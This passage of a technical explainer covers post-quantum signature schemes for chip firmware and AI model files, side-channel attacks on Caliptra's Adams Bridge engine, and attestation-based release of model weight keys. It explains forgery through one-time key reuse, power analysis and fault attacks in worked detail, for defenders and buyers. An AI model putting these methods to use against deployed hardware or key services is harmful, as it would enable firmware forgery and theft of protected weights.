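| Digit to sign | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Value in the signature | H²(x1) | x2 | H³(x3) | H(x4) | H(x5) | H²(x6) |
| Further hashes by the verifier | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The verifier hashes the firmware, works out the same six digits and completes each chain. If all six results match the public key, the signature is valid.

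The checksum is needed because anyone can move forward along a chain. Without it, an attacker could hash the first value once more and turn the signature on 2031 into a signature on 3031. Raising a digit of the digest lowers the checksum. For 3031 the checksum is 5, or 11 in base 4, so the attacker would need an earlier value in chain 6 and would have to run the hash function backwards to get it, which nobody knows how to do.

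The signature on 2031 alone does not let an attacker sign any other digest, but a second signature with the same secrets does. Suppose the signer also signs 0312, whose checksum is again 12. The attacker now has two values from most of the chains and can start from the earlier one in each. The two signatures together let the attacker sign 42 new digests out of the 256 possible, including 1221. To get malicious firmware accepted, the attacker changes a few unused bytes until its digest is one of the 42, which takes about six tries on average. Real digests are much longer, but Cooper and colleagues warn that two signatures from one key make forgery computationally feasible there too.

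### From one signature to a million

A manufacturer needs to sign many firmware releases, and putting a separate public key in the chip for each would take too much space. Ralph Merkle's hash tree lets the chip store a single long-term public key instead. With eight one-time keys, the signer hashes each public key to get the leaves h0 to h7, then hashes neighbouring values together in pairs, level by level, until one value remains. This value is called the root, and it serves as the long-term public key.

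Suppose the signer uses key number 2. The verifier calculates that public key and its leaf h2 from the one-time signature. The signer supplies h3, the hash of the pair h0 and h1, and the hash that covers h4 to h7. Starting with h2, the verifier hashes in each of these values in turn and compares the final hash with the root. Eight keys need three of these helper values, and each doubling of the keys adds one. A tree of height 20 therefore covers 2^20 signatures, a little over a million, with 20 helper values in each.

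XMSS differs from LMS mainly in what goes into each hash. Both add a label marking where in the structure the hash occurs, so that no two calculations are the same. XMSS also combines the input with a pseudorandom mask, and needs extra hashing to produce the label and mask.

The weak point of both schemes is the state, a counter that tracks which one-time key comes next. An ordinary private key can sit in a backup for years, but restoring an LMS key from a backup also restores the old counter, so the signer starts reusing one-time keys. A power cut can have the same effect if the operating system is holding the new count in temporary memory and has not yet written it to disk. Cooper and colleagues therefore require signing to take place in dedicated hardware that saves the new count before releasing a signature and does not export the private key, even in encrypted form.

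But a manufacturer that cannot copy its key may lose it when the hardware fails. Cooper and colleagues suggest a two-level tree, in which a top key signs the roots of smaller trees held on several machines. The US National Security Agency (NSA) does not permit this for its own systems. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) reports that the agency allows only the single-tree forms of LMS and XMSS and has not explained why. The remaining option, also from Cooper and colleagues, is to create independent keys on separate machines and have devices accept any of them. The chip maker has to include all these keys in its list before production. NIST's *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures HBS* page records feedback on the export ban and public discussion of alternatives, so the ban may change.

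### SLH-DSA: the same idea without a counter

SLH-DSA removes the counter by making the tree so large that the signer can pick a place in it at random. The scheme is based on the SPHINCS+ submission, and NIST approved it in August 2024 as FIPS 205 (Federal Register, 2024). Its smallest version, SLH-DSA-128s, has 2^63 places, about nine billion billion. That tree is too large to compute in full, but a short secret seed determines every key in it, so the signer can generate only the parts on the path from the chosen place to the root.

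Two messages are occasionally assigned the same bottom-level key at random, so these keys are designed to tolerate some reuse. In SLH-DSA-128s, each one consists of 14 sets of 4,096 secret values. The message's digest selects one value from each set, and the signature reveals those 14 values. A second message signed with the same key reveals up to 14 more, but this helps a forger little because the forged message's digest would almost always require values that are still secret. Seven layers of trees sit above these keys, and one-time signatures link each layer to the one above.

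The signature has to include all of this material, so it takes up 7,856 bytes in the smallest version and 29,792 bytes in SLH-DSA-256s, the most compact version at the highest security level.

### ML-DSA: commit, challenge, respond, reject

ML-DSA rests on a problem about systems of equations with small errors in them. The public key contains a matrix A and a result T, and the private key contains two sets of small numbers, S1 and S2:

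T = A·S1 + S2

All calculations use remainders after division by 8,380,417. If S2 were zero, anyone could find S1 with school algebra. The small unknown errors in S2 make every known method of finding S1 impractically slow at the sizes ML-DSA uses.

To sign, the owner proves knowledge of S1 and S2 without revealing them. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) builds the scheme from these steps, given here without the compression that keeps the signatures short:

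1. **Commitment.** The signer picks fresh random numbers y from a limited range, computes A·y and rounds the result to get w.
2. **Challenge.** The signer hashes w together with the message, and turns the hash into a set of small numbers c.
3. **Response.** The signer computes z = y + S1·c.
4. **Rejection.** If any number in z is too close to the edge of its range, the signer discards everything and starts again with a new y. The signer runs a similar check on the part that involves S2.

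The signature consists mainly of z and the hash from which c is derived. The verifier computes A·z − T·c. The terms with S1 cancel, leaving A·y − S2·c, which is close enough to A·y to round to the same w with the help of a hint in the signature. The verifier hashes this w with the message and checks that the result matches the hash in the signature. A forger can easily choose c and z first and calculate a w that fits them, but hashing that w with the message will give a different challenge.

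The rejection step keeps signatures from leaking the private key. For one number in a signature, suppose y can be anywhere from −100 to 100 and S1·c is between −5 and 5. If z comes out as 103, then S1·c must be at least 3, which reveals something about the private key. Enough such signatures would reveal the whole key. If the signer publishes only results from −95 to 95, every value in that range is equally likely whatever the secret is. Each number rarely fails this check, but an ML-DSA-87 signature contains 1,792 of them and all must pass, so the signer needs 3.85 attempts on average.

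Using the same y for two different messages would expose the private key, because subtracting one response from the other removes y. ML-DSA does not need a counter to prevent this. By default, the signer derives y from the message, a secret stored with the key, and new random data, so a bad random number generator alone does not make y repeat. The private key can still leak physically while the chip uses it.

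### Sizes and costs

The ML-DSA sizes below come from FIPS 204, and the SLH-DSA sizes come from FIPS 205. The LMS and XMSS sizes are calculated from the parameters that Cooper and colleagues list, for trees of height 20 with 192-bit hashes. The hash counts are averages calculated from the same parameters.

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Work to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 (elliptic curve) | 96 | 96 | Two multiplications of a curve point |
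| LMS | 48 | 1,740 | About 410 hashes |
| XMSS | 52 | 1,732 | About 1,450 hashes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | About 2,100 hashes |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | About 4,500 hashes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | Generating A, then matrix arithmetic |

With LMS, a designer can choose longer hash chains, which cut the signature to 1,140 bytes but raise the number of hashes needed to check it to about 3,450. *Stateful Hash-Based Signature (SHBS) Benchmark Data for XMSS and LMS* (2025) compares many such settings for system designers.

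None of these overheads should decide the choice for a data-centre chip, which checks its firmware once per start or update. Even at a microsecond per hash, which is slow for dedicated hardware, LMS would take less than half a millisecond and SLH-DSA-256s less than five milliseconds. ML-DSA is also fast with suitable circuits. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) reports 26, 61 and 31 microseconds for ML-DSA's three phases, presumably key generation, signing and verification, on Caliptra's post-quantum engine. These times come from a synthesised 5-nanometre design at 600 MHz.

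Size matters more in attestation. A report comes with a chain of certificates, each of which contains a public key and a signature. In a chain of four, the keys and signatures take up 768 bytes with P-384, almost 29 kilobytes with ML-DSA-87, and over 119 kilobytes with SLH-DSA-256s. LMS would keep the chain small, but it suits devices that derive their keys with DICE poorly. They recalculate the same private key every time they start, so the LMS signature counter would return to zero unless the chip stored it separately. ML-DSA is therefore the practical choice for attestation keys.

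### What to put in the boot ROM

The argument for using LMS or XMSS for the boot signature is that they need few assumptions. A forger would have to find an input that produces a given hash, and if that became possible, the measurements and most other parts of secure boot would fail too. Both schemes also require the signer to keep a counter so that no one-time key is used twice, which is practical for firmware because a manufacturer signs perhaps a few hundred files a year, in a guarded room with a written procedure. At that rate, a tree of height 20, which allows about a million signatures, would last more than a thousand years.

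The counter remains a risk, however, because a mistake in the signing room can create a permanent flaw in every chip. The 192-bit hashes also have a subtler weakness. A signer with the enormous computing power needed for about 2^96 hash calculations could prepare two files that share one valid signature, then show auditors the harmless one, although outsiders could not. In the mailing-list discussion under Moody's *Update on SP 800-208* (2024), a participant asked NIST to state clearly whether a guarantee against such an attack by the signer is missing. A device that also measures its firmware with a longer hash would still record different measurements for the two files.

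ML-DSA avoids the counter but depends on newer mathematics. NIST bases its security on two problems, one of which the standard describes as a nonstandard variant of a better-known problem. ML-DSA survived NIST's public competition, which began in 2016 and drew 82 submissions, but in 2022 Ward Beullens broke the recommended smallest version of Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round, in a weekend on a laptop. More recently, the testing company atsec wrote that Anthropic's Claude had weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme. Neither attack applies to ML-DSA, but they are a reason for caution about a choice that nobody can reverse.

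SLH-DSA has the conservative mathematics of LMS but doesn't need the counter, and its signature size is less of a problem here than its reputation suggests. The largest signature in the table would take up about 11% of the 256 kibibytes of data memory that the CHIPS Alliance gives Caliptra's processor. A bigger obstacle is that the NSA leaves SLH-DSA out of its approved suite, so the government's most sensitive systems could not use a chip that relied on it.

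A chip maker with a disciplined signing operation has good reason to use LMS for the boot ROM. One that doubts it can protect a counter for 15 years is safer with ML-DSA, which the chip probably needs for attestation anyway.

### Whether to sign twice

A manufacturer can also sign each firmware file with both an elliptic-curve key and a post-quantum key. If the ROM requires both signatures to be valid, a forger has to break both schemes. If it accepts either one, a forger only has to break the weaker scheme, so adding the second signature makes the device less secure.

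Caliptra pairs P-384 with either LMS or ML-DSA. *Towards ML-KEM & ML-DSA on OpenTitan* (Abdulrahman, Oberhansl et al.) supports this approach, arguing that it is sensible to deploy new algorithms alongside established ones today and that hardware of the next decade will probably need both. Its experiment also suggests that supporting both takes little extra silicon. The team extended the arithmetic unit of OpenTitan, another open root of trust, so that circuits meant for RSA and elliptic curves could also run the lattice schemes. Operations ran roughly six to nine times faster than in software on the unmodified unit, and the whole chip design grew by less than 2%, not counting additional data memory.

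The argument against double signing is that it adds complexity, which circuit area doesn't measure. The ROM needs two verification routines that nobody can patch, and the manufacturer has to protect, rotate and revoke two sets of keys. Caliptra's own specifications assign different pairs of algorithms to the same configuration code, a kind of confusion that is less likely with a single scheme. The NSA has said it is confident in its chosen algorithms and does not require combining algorithms for security, while the German and French security agencies recommend combining lattice schemes with classical ones for now.

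The case for adding an older signature scheme is stronger with ML-DSA than with LMS. An elliptic-curve signature alongside ML-DSA protects against a mathematical break of ML-DSA, but only until a quantum computer can forge elliptic-curve signatures. A mathematical break of LMS is much less likely, so a second signature there mostly protects against a reused one-time key or a bug in the new code. For a ROM that must last 15 years, double signing with ML-DSA seems justified, provided that independent reviewers test the rule requiring both signatures as closely as they test the two algorithms.

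### The deadlines in late 2026

American rules set most of the deadlines chip makers work towards. The NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite (CNSA) 2.0 covers national security systems, which include classified networks and important military systems. It approves ML-DSA-87 for every signing use, including firmware. It also permits LMS and XMSS for software and firmware, and an earlier edition of the NSA's guidance recommends LMS with the 192-bit hash.

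New purchases for these systems must support CNSA 2.0 from 1 January 2027. *The 2027 Procurement Gate* notes that the NSA allows exceptions, for example for products it has already validated, until the validation expires. Slides by the NSA's Morgan Stern (2026) give the later dates. For firmware, trackr.live's blog post *CNSA 2.0 and the PQC Migration Reality Check for 2026* (2026) says that LMS or XMSS goes from preferred to mandatory in 2030, although ML-DSA-87 is now acceptable too.

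President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which covers other federal systems, on 22 June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it brings the government's previous target of 2035 forward by four to five years. Agencies must first inventory their most important systems, according to SecurityWeek.

| Date | Requirement | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases support CNSA 2.0, with exceptions | National security |
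| 2030 | All equipment capable of quantum-resistant operation | National security |
| 31 December 2030 | Post-quantum key establishment | Federal agencies' high-value and high-impact systems |
| 2031 | All systems quantum-resistant | National security |
| 31 December 2031 | Post-quantum signatures | Federal agencies' high-value and high-impact systems |
| 2035 | Quantum-vulnerable public-key methods disallowed (proposed) | Users of NIST's standards |

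The last row comes from NIST's draft transition plan of November 2024, which would also discourage RSA-2048 after 2030. Stern's slides from March 2026 still describe the 2035 date as proposed.

None of these rules directly binds a private AI company that runs its own servers, but they affect it through its suppliers. A chip maker that wants to sell to the government has to design the post-quantum checks into the ROM, and will probably sell the same chips to everyone. A company that orders accelerators in 2026 can ask in writing for these checks, which it cannot add later.

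### Signing a model

A server also needs to know that the weights it loads are the ones the developer released. An attacker who can't read a model may still gain by replacing it with a version that behaves differently, or by changing a small part of it. Suppose a one-terabyte model consists of 200 files, or shards, of five gigabytes each. Signing and checking it works as follows:

1. The developer hashes every shard and any other file that affects the model's behaviour, such as its configuration.
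2. The developer writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest, together with the model's name and version number.
3. The developer signs the manifest.
4. At loading time, the server checks the manifest's signature with a public key it already trusts.
5. The server hashes each file and compares it with the manifest. It refuses to load the model if a hash differs, a file is missing or there is one too many.

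The manifest is a few tens of kilobytes, and a single signature on it protects the whole terabyte. Hashing takes most of the time. A processor core that hashes two gigabytes per second needs more than eight minutes for the whole model, but 50 cores working on different shards can finish in about ten seconds if storage can supply the data fast enough. A server that runs only part of a model can check just its own shards.

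The server should copy each file into the confidential virtual machine's protected memory and check that copy, just as the H100 copies its firmware into protected memory and checks it there. NIST notes that anyone who signs a digest of large content needs a digest strong enough for the signature, which for ML-DSA-87 means 512 bits. Many manifests use SHA-256, which produces 256-bit digests.

The trade-offs for model files differ from those for the boot ROM. Developers can update the software that verifies a model, so they can correct a wrong choice of algorithm. Even a 30-kilobyte signature is negligible beside a terabyte of weights. Either ML-DSA or SLH-DSA will do, and there is hardly any reason to use LMS, which requires the signer to maintain a counter.

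The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for this in 2025. A model's publisher puts the manifest in a separate signature file and can sign it with an ordinary private key, with a company certificate or through Sigstore. Sigstore is a public service that ties a signature to an online identity, such as an email account, and records it in a log that anyone can inspect. The tools released with the specification sign with elliptic-curve keys, so their signatures are not quantum-resistant. A developer who wants long-term protection can add an ML-DSA signature over the same manifest and have its servers require both. This needs no new hardware because the verifier is software.

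As with firmware, a valid signature proves only that the holder of a particular key approved exactly these files, not that the model is safe or that nobody tampered with its training data. The server also needs rollback protection, which the version number in the manifest makes possible.

A signature also does not conceal the weights, which stay secret only if the shards are encrypted under the weight key. Anyone who obtains a signed but unencrypted weight file can read and run it, and a buyer of stolen weights can use a public manifest to confirm that they are genuine.

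## Keeping secret keys from leaking out of the security hardware

The mathematical argument for ML-DSA's security assumes that a forger sees only public keys, messages and signatures. An attacker with physical access to the chip can also measure how much power it draws while signing, which depends on the values it is processing, including the secret key. A longer key hardly helps, because the attacker doesn't have to solve the equations that protect the key.

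### How power use gives away a key

A circuit that stores a bit draws a small burst of current when the bit changes. *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks* (Saarinen, 2025) explains that bits that stay the same leak little information, and that changes also show up in the electromagnetic field around the chip. A four-bit register draws slightly more power when it goes from 0000 to 0111 than from 0000 to 0001, because three bits change instead of one.

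Take a toy version of signing. The chip multiplies a secret number s by a public number c that differs for each signature, divides by 13 and stores the remainder in an empty register. For every possible s, the attacker can calculate how many bits would change and compare that with the measurements:

| Public number c | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits changed if s = 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
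| Bits changed if s = 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bits changed if s = 11 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Measured power (arbitrary units) | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The measurements fit s = 7 better than any other possible value. On a real chip, thousands of other circuits are switching at the same time, so the attacker needs many measurements before the right guess stands out. This method is called correlation power analysis.

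The attack works because it recovers the key in small pieces. The secret S1 in ML-DSA-87 consists of 1,792 numbers, each with 8,380,417 possible values in the form the chip uses for multiplication. Testing the numbers one at a time takes about 15 billion guesses in total, while guessing them all together would be infeasible.

Fault injection means disturbing the chip, for example with the voltage and clock glitches described earlier, so that it makes a mistake an attacker can use. A mistake during verification may let forged firmware through, and one during signing can reveal the key. Suppose a chip signs without fresh randomness, so that the same message always gives the same y, the number that hides the key in ML-DSA's response. If a fault changes the challenge c in one of two signatures on that message, the attacker can recover S1 by subtracting the responses, because both use the same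 y. Adding fresh randomness to every signature prevents this.

### The first attack on Adams Bridge

In January 2025, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh published the first power-analysis attack on Adams Bridge, Caliptra's post-quantum engine, in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*. They loaded an early version of the design onto a CW305 test board with an Artix-7 FPGA, a chip that can be configured to implement a design before it is manufactured. That version had no masking or shuffling, the main defences against power analysis, and was not documented as resistant to such attacks.

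The researchers measured the step that multiplies S1 by c. After about 10,000 measurements, the correct value stood out from all the others. Comparable attacks on another hardware implementation of the same scheme had needed 66,000 and 70,000 measurements.

Caliptra clears the engine's registers between operations so that no secrets remain. This safety feature helped the researchers, because they knew each register started at zero and did not have to guess its previous contents. Clearing registers is still good practice, and the current specification requires it, but the other defences must work even when the attacker knows the starting state.

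Karabulut and Azarderakhsh claim in their abstract to extract Caliptra's secret keys, but their results cover individual numbers in S1. Repeating the analysis for the rest should yield all of S1, and they explain how to derive the other secret parts from it. They also blame the engine's deterministic signing and argue that fresh randomness would make c unpredictable. This seems too optimistic, because anyone can compute c from the hash in a finished signature. The fault attack above is a stronger reason to add randomness.

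The time needed to attack a working machine depends on how often the attacker can make the chip sign. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh imagine an attacker feeding Caliptra different firmware so that it issues new certificates. If each certificate required a ten-second restart, 10,000 of them would take about 28 hours, which is too long for a brief visit but feasible for someone who keeps the machine. A chip that signs attestation reports on request could produce 10,000 signatures in a few seconds. Attacking a finished chip would probably take more measurements than attacking the test board, because the finished chip's signal is weaker and the rest of the chip adds noise.

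### Masking, shuffling and constant time

Masking splits each secret into random shares. In the toy example, the chip might split s = 7 into 10 and 10, whose sum leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 13. For the next signature, it might use 2 and 5. The chip multiplies each share by c separately. With c = 2, the shares 10 and 10 each become 20, which leaves a remainder of 7. Adding the two 7s gives 14, which leaves a remainder of 1, the same result as multiplying s by 2 directly. Each share is random by itself, so the power used to process it reveals nothing about s.

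Multiplication by a public number is easy to mask, but rounding and comparison require the shares to interact, which takes special circuits and more randomness. Saarinen points out that RSA and elliptic-curve schemes have essentially one operation to protect, while ML-DSA may need a dozen different masked circuits.

Shuffling processes the numbers in a random order, so the attacker does not know which part of a measurement belongs to which number. Constant-time arithmetic takes the same time whatever the secret values are. ML-DSA signing time still varies because the algorithm discards some attempts, but the scheme is designed so that the number of attempts does not reveal the key.

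Adams Bridge uses all three, but it masks only part of the calculation. To multiply long lists of numbers quickly, the chip converts them into another form with a number theoretic transform (NTT), multiplies them element by element and converts the result back in eight layers. According to the CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification*, the design masks the multiplication and the first layer of the conversion back, but relies on shuffling for the other seven layers because masking an NTT takes at least four times the area and adds four times the delay.

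| Version, on a 5-nanometre process | Logic (mm²) | Memory (mm²) | Total (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA, unprotected | 0.0146 | 0.0220 | 0.0366 |
| ML-DSA, protected | 0.0921 | 0.0220 | 0.114 |
| ML-DSA and ML-KEM, protected, current specification | 0.0860 | 0.0236 | 0.1096 |

Protection makes the logic about six times larger and an average signature 38% slower. The current version from the CHIPS Alliance is slightly smaller even though it adds ML-KEM. In *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, two of the designers, Bisheh-Niasar and Emre Karabulut of Microsoft, describe a redesigned circuit for taking remainders that no longer converts between two kinds of masking. Merve Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, who co-wrote the attack, have since proposed their own circuit. In *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (2026), they report that it is 12 times faster than Caliptra's and uses 87%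 fewer of an FPGA's lookup tables, its basic logic elements.

The 61 microseconds that Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues give for ML-DSA signing cover only one attempt, as the CHIPS Alliance's figures show. A complete signature takes nearly four attempts on average, or about 245 microseconds, which is still fast enough for attestation. An engine ten times larger would take up only about one square millimetre, so a data-centre accelerator could include much more masking than Adams Bridge has.

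### What the leakage tests show

The designers checked their defences with test vector leakage assessment. The tester records the chip's power use many times with one fixed input and many times with random inputs, then compares the averages at every moment:

t = (m1 − m2) / √(v1/n1 + v2/n2)

Here m is a group's average, v its variance (how much the measurements vary) and n its number of measurements. A t above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates that the power depends on the data. More measurements reveal smaller differences. With 10,000 measurements split equally between the two groups, the averages must differ by about 9% of the standard deviation to reach the threshold, compared with about 0.9% for a million measurements.

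Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues report that tests with up to one million measurements confirmed "the elimination of first-order leakage in critical datapaths". A first-order test compares averages at one moment at a time. Masking with two shares is designed to pass such a test, but an attacker can still combine measurements from the moments when the chip handles each share. This takes more data because combining the measurements also combines their noise. A pass is also weak evidence of security against an attacker who has practised on an identical chip, and it covers only the operations that were measured. Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut present results only for the multiplication and the conversion back, the two operations that contain masking.

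Saarinen simulated the whole signing process in version 1.0.1, which already had the countermeasures, and counted the bits that changed in every clock cycle. In 11,000 simulated measurements, the largest t-value was 185, which occurred when the chip unpacked the unmasked private key, before any masked multiplication began. He also found a t-value of 81 in the multiplication unit and suspects bugs in the masked circuits. He concludes that the design is not really masked, because it leaves the secret key unprotected in several places.

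The largest of these leaks lies outside the operations for which the designers present results, so a claim about "critical" operations depends heavily on which operations count as critical. The leak in the multiplication unit conflicts with their report that the multiplication passed. The difference may come partly from the method, since the designers measured an FPGA, where electrical noise can hide a small leak, while Saarinen's simulation had no such noise. Saarinen detected leakage but did not recover a key, and he says the engine may be safe in practice because it moves so many bits at once that an attacker learns little about any one of them.

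The dispute over the seven unmasked layers is harder to settle. The designers argue that an attacker has to guess two 23-bit numbers at once, with 2^46 possibilities, and that shuffling adds to the difficulty. Iskander and Kirah (2026) reply in *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* that an attacker can combine faint clues from the entire calculation without guessing each pair separately. They also found in the source code that shuffling chooses among only 64 orders per layer, out of about 2^296 possible orders of 64 items.

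In an idealised simulation of ML-KEM, their approach recovered every number in the conversion. They do not claim to have extracted a key from Adams Bridge, and they report that nobody had published a full key recovery from the protected version by September 2026. Their preprint warrants caution because its third version withdraws many earlier claims and reverses one of its leakage results.

*Exploiting noisy single-bit leakage in ML-DSA* (Bashiri, Geuenich and Mittmann, 2026), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, gives another reason to protect more than the multiplication. It finds that very noisy information about a single bit of y, collected over many signatures, can be enough to recover the key. Adams Bridge protects the addition of y only by shuffling. The evidence so far suggests that the protected engine is much harder to attack than the 2024 version, but doesn't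 prove it safe from someone who possesses it and can measure it for weeks.

### Checking signatures and making them

Verifying a signature uses only public data, so an attacker who measures power use during a boot ROM's signature check learns no secrets. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Big Number (OTBN) Accelerator Hardware Extensions for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, OpenTitan already supports SLH-DSA verification for secure boot, but its designers recommend a separate coprocessor where side-channel resistance matters. The boot ROM still needs leakage protection for other work, such as deriving keys from the unique device secret.

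The main physical threat to verification is a fault. Because a single yes-or-no bit would be easy to flip, Adams Bridge returns a 64-byte value that firmware compares with part of the signature. Saarinen found that when the engine stopped early on an invalid signature, it returned 64 zero bytes. A forged signature with zeros in that place would have matched, whatever the message. Caliptra's developers had already added a firmware check that rejects such signatures, but the hardware documentation did not mention the need for it. Saarinen thought the new check looked vulnerable to a glitch. He could not test this because the firmware was unfinished in May 2025, so a buyer should ask for fault-injection results on the finished chip.

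A device that signs attestation reports is more exposed, because it uses its private key on a machine that an adversary may own, and the adversary can request as many signatures as the device will make. Limiting the rate of signing makes the attack take longer. Changing the attestation key when the firmware changes, as DICE does, helps after a software leak, but an attacker with the measuring equipment can repeat the attack on the new key.

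Adams Bridge can also recompute the private key from a short stored seed each time it signs, which saves memory. Correlation power analysis requires an operation that combines the secret with a changing public number. Key generation has no such operation, so the designers left it unmasked. However, if the device regenerates the same key many times, an attacker can average away the noise in the power measurements, and might then recognise the secret values after practising on an identical chip. ML-KEM has a similar weakness when a device keeps one private key for a long time, because an attacker can send the device many messages to process.

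A company's most valuable key is the firmware signing key on its signing server, because a thief could use it to affect every chip that accepts it. The company can keep the server in a locked room, so the more likely threats are insiders and remote attackers. Remote attackers may still be able to use timing to learn about the key. Project Eleven's *PQ Implementation Vulnerabilities Volume 1* describes a timing leak in the ML-DSA code of RustCrypto, a software library. Updating the library fixes the flaw, but if the key has already leaked, the company also has to revoke it.

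### Hardware security modules and FIPS 140-3

A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device that creates, stores and uses keys without exposing them to the server. Software sends it the hash of a firmware file and gets back a signature. An HSM can also keep a log, erase its keys when somebody tampers with it, and require several employees to approve a signature. Caliptra keeps its keys in hardware too, but leaves physical protection to each chip maker.

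FIPS 140-3 is the American standard for testing such modules, and it has four levels. Its physical requirements are roughly these:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque enclosure, with seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases the keys when someone opens a cover; protection or testing against abnormal voltage and temperature |
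| 4 | Sensors around the whole module that trigger erasure; active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature; measures against fault injection |

A product can have different levels in different areas, so buyers should check its physical-security level as well as its overall one. Even a Level 3 post-quantum module may not have been tested for leakage. Saarinen said in May 2025 that testing for post-quantum modules concentrated on correct results and a checklist of requirements, and that leakage tests for Level 3 and above were only slowly arriving. A module could therefore erase its keys when someone opened the case but still leak them through its power cable.

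Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, can give better evidence than a FIPS level alone about a chip that signs reports in somebody else's building, because its evaluators try to break the product. They score each attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, samples and equipment it takes. In Saarinen's example, an attack that takes an expert, specialised equipment and up to a month scores 28 points. A product with that weakness could meet the scheme's fourth level of resistance but not its fifth, which starts at 31.

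An HSM protects a key from being copied, but it cannot verify that a request to use the key is legitimate. An attacker who takes over the server that builds firmware can send the HSM the hash of a malicious file and receive a valid signature. The people approving each release therefore need to check the file on a separate machine.

Developers can also use an HSM to protect stored weight keys. The HSM holds a master key that encrypts them, and the key release service uses the HSM to decrypt a weight key when a server needs to load a model. An HSM has far too little capacity to run a large model itself, so the weight key has to go to the server, and the release service must first check whether that server can be trusted.

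## Checking a machine before releasing the key to the weights

The key release service decides whether to send the 32-byte key to a model's weights to a server in someone else's building. It cannot inspect the server directly, and the server's administrator may be the attacker. It therefore relies on attestation reports signed by the server's hardware, which the administrator cannot alter without invalidating the signature.

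### One release from start to finish

Suppose a developer has trained a one-terabyte model and wants to run it on a rented server with eight H100s. The developer encrypts the weights under a weight key, copies the encrypted files to the cloud provider's storage and gives the key only to the release service. An unencrypted copy left over from training would make the rest pointless, so the developer destroys it or guards it just as closely. The release then works as follows:

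1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, and the processor's security hardware measures the software it starts from.
2. The virtual machine contacts the release service, which replies with a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
3. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair in its protected memory. It hashes the nonce together with the temporary public key and asks the processor for a report that includes this hash.
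4. The virtual machine asks each GPU for a report that includes the same nonce.
5. It sends the service all nine reports, their certificates and the temporary public key.
6. The service checks everything against its release policy. If any check fails, it sends no key.
7. If every check passes, the service encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key and sends the result.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the weight key with its temporary private key and uses it to decrypt the weights.

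Without the nonce, the host could reply with an old report. The service would then encrypt the weight key with that report's temporary key, whose private half an attacker may have extracted since. The host carries all these messages and can copy or block them, but it can't decrypt the weight key because the private half of the current temporary key stays in the virtual machine.

### Checking a GPU's report

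Gu and colleagues traced how Nvidia's software verifies an H100. The verifier is a program that runs inside the confidential virtual machine, and it starts with a chain of five certificates:

| Certificate | Source | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key that checks the report |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies this particular GPU as genuine |
| Provisioner | Driver | Contains the key that checks device identity certificates |
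| Model | Driver | Links the provisioner to the root |
| Root | Driver, then replaced | Nvidia's self-signed starting point |

A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate and a matching false chain, so the verifier replaces the root with its own copy. It checks the signatures up the chain and queries Nvidia's online service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. The host can block these queries, so the verifier must treat a missing response as a failure.

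The report contains 64 measurement records, each holding the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware). The verifier uses these versions to download signed lists of reference values from Nvidia, checks the lists' signatures through a second certificate chain, and compares the measurements with the reference values. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

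This comparison can detect modified firmware but not outdated firmware, because the verifier uses the reference values for whichever version the report lists. An unmodified old version therefore passes. Unless Nvidia has revoked something in the chain, only a minimum version set in the developer's policy will block it.

If the verifier runs in the virtual machine that requests the weight key, an attacker could try to replace it with one that approves every GPU. The release service can therefore rely on the verifier's result only if the processor's measurement of the virtual machine covers the verifier's code. Sending the GPU reports to the service, as in step 5, avoids this problem, but the service then has to check every GPU itself.

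### A release policy and two requests

A policy for the eight-GPU server, which here has an AMD processor, might look like this:

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Nonce | Issued in the last minute and not used before |
| Processor's certificates | Lead to the service's own copy of AMD's root; none revoked |
| Processor's firmware | At or above the developer's minimum version |
| Debugging | Off |
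| Virtual machine | Measurement on the approved list |
| Temporary public key | Matches the hash in the processor's report |
| GPU identities | Eight different GPUs, each with a valid chain; none revoked |
| GPU measurements | Match Nvidia's reference values |
| GPU versions | VBIOS 96.00.BC.00.01 or later; driver 570 or later |
| Revocation service unavailable | Refuse |

The GPU versions are real. Gu and colleagues give them as the minimum for Nvidia's mode that lets one confidential virtual machine use several H100s. Their own test server had the older VBIOS 96.00.61.00.01. (The version fields are hexadecimal, so BC is higher than 61.)

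The first server sends nine reports with the right nonce. Its virtual machine is on the approved list, and all eight GPUs have VBIOS 96.00.BC.00.01 and driver 570.86.15. Every check passes, so the service encrypts the weight key and sends it.

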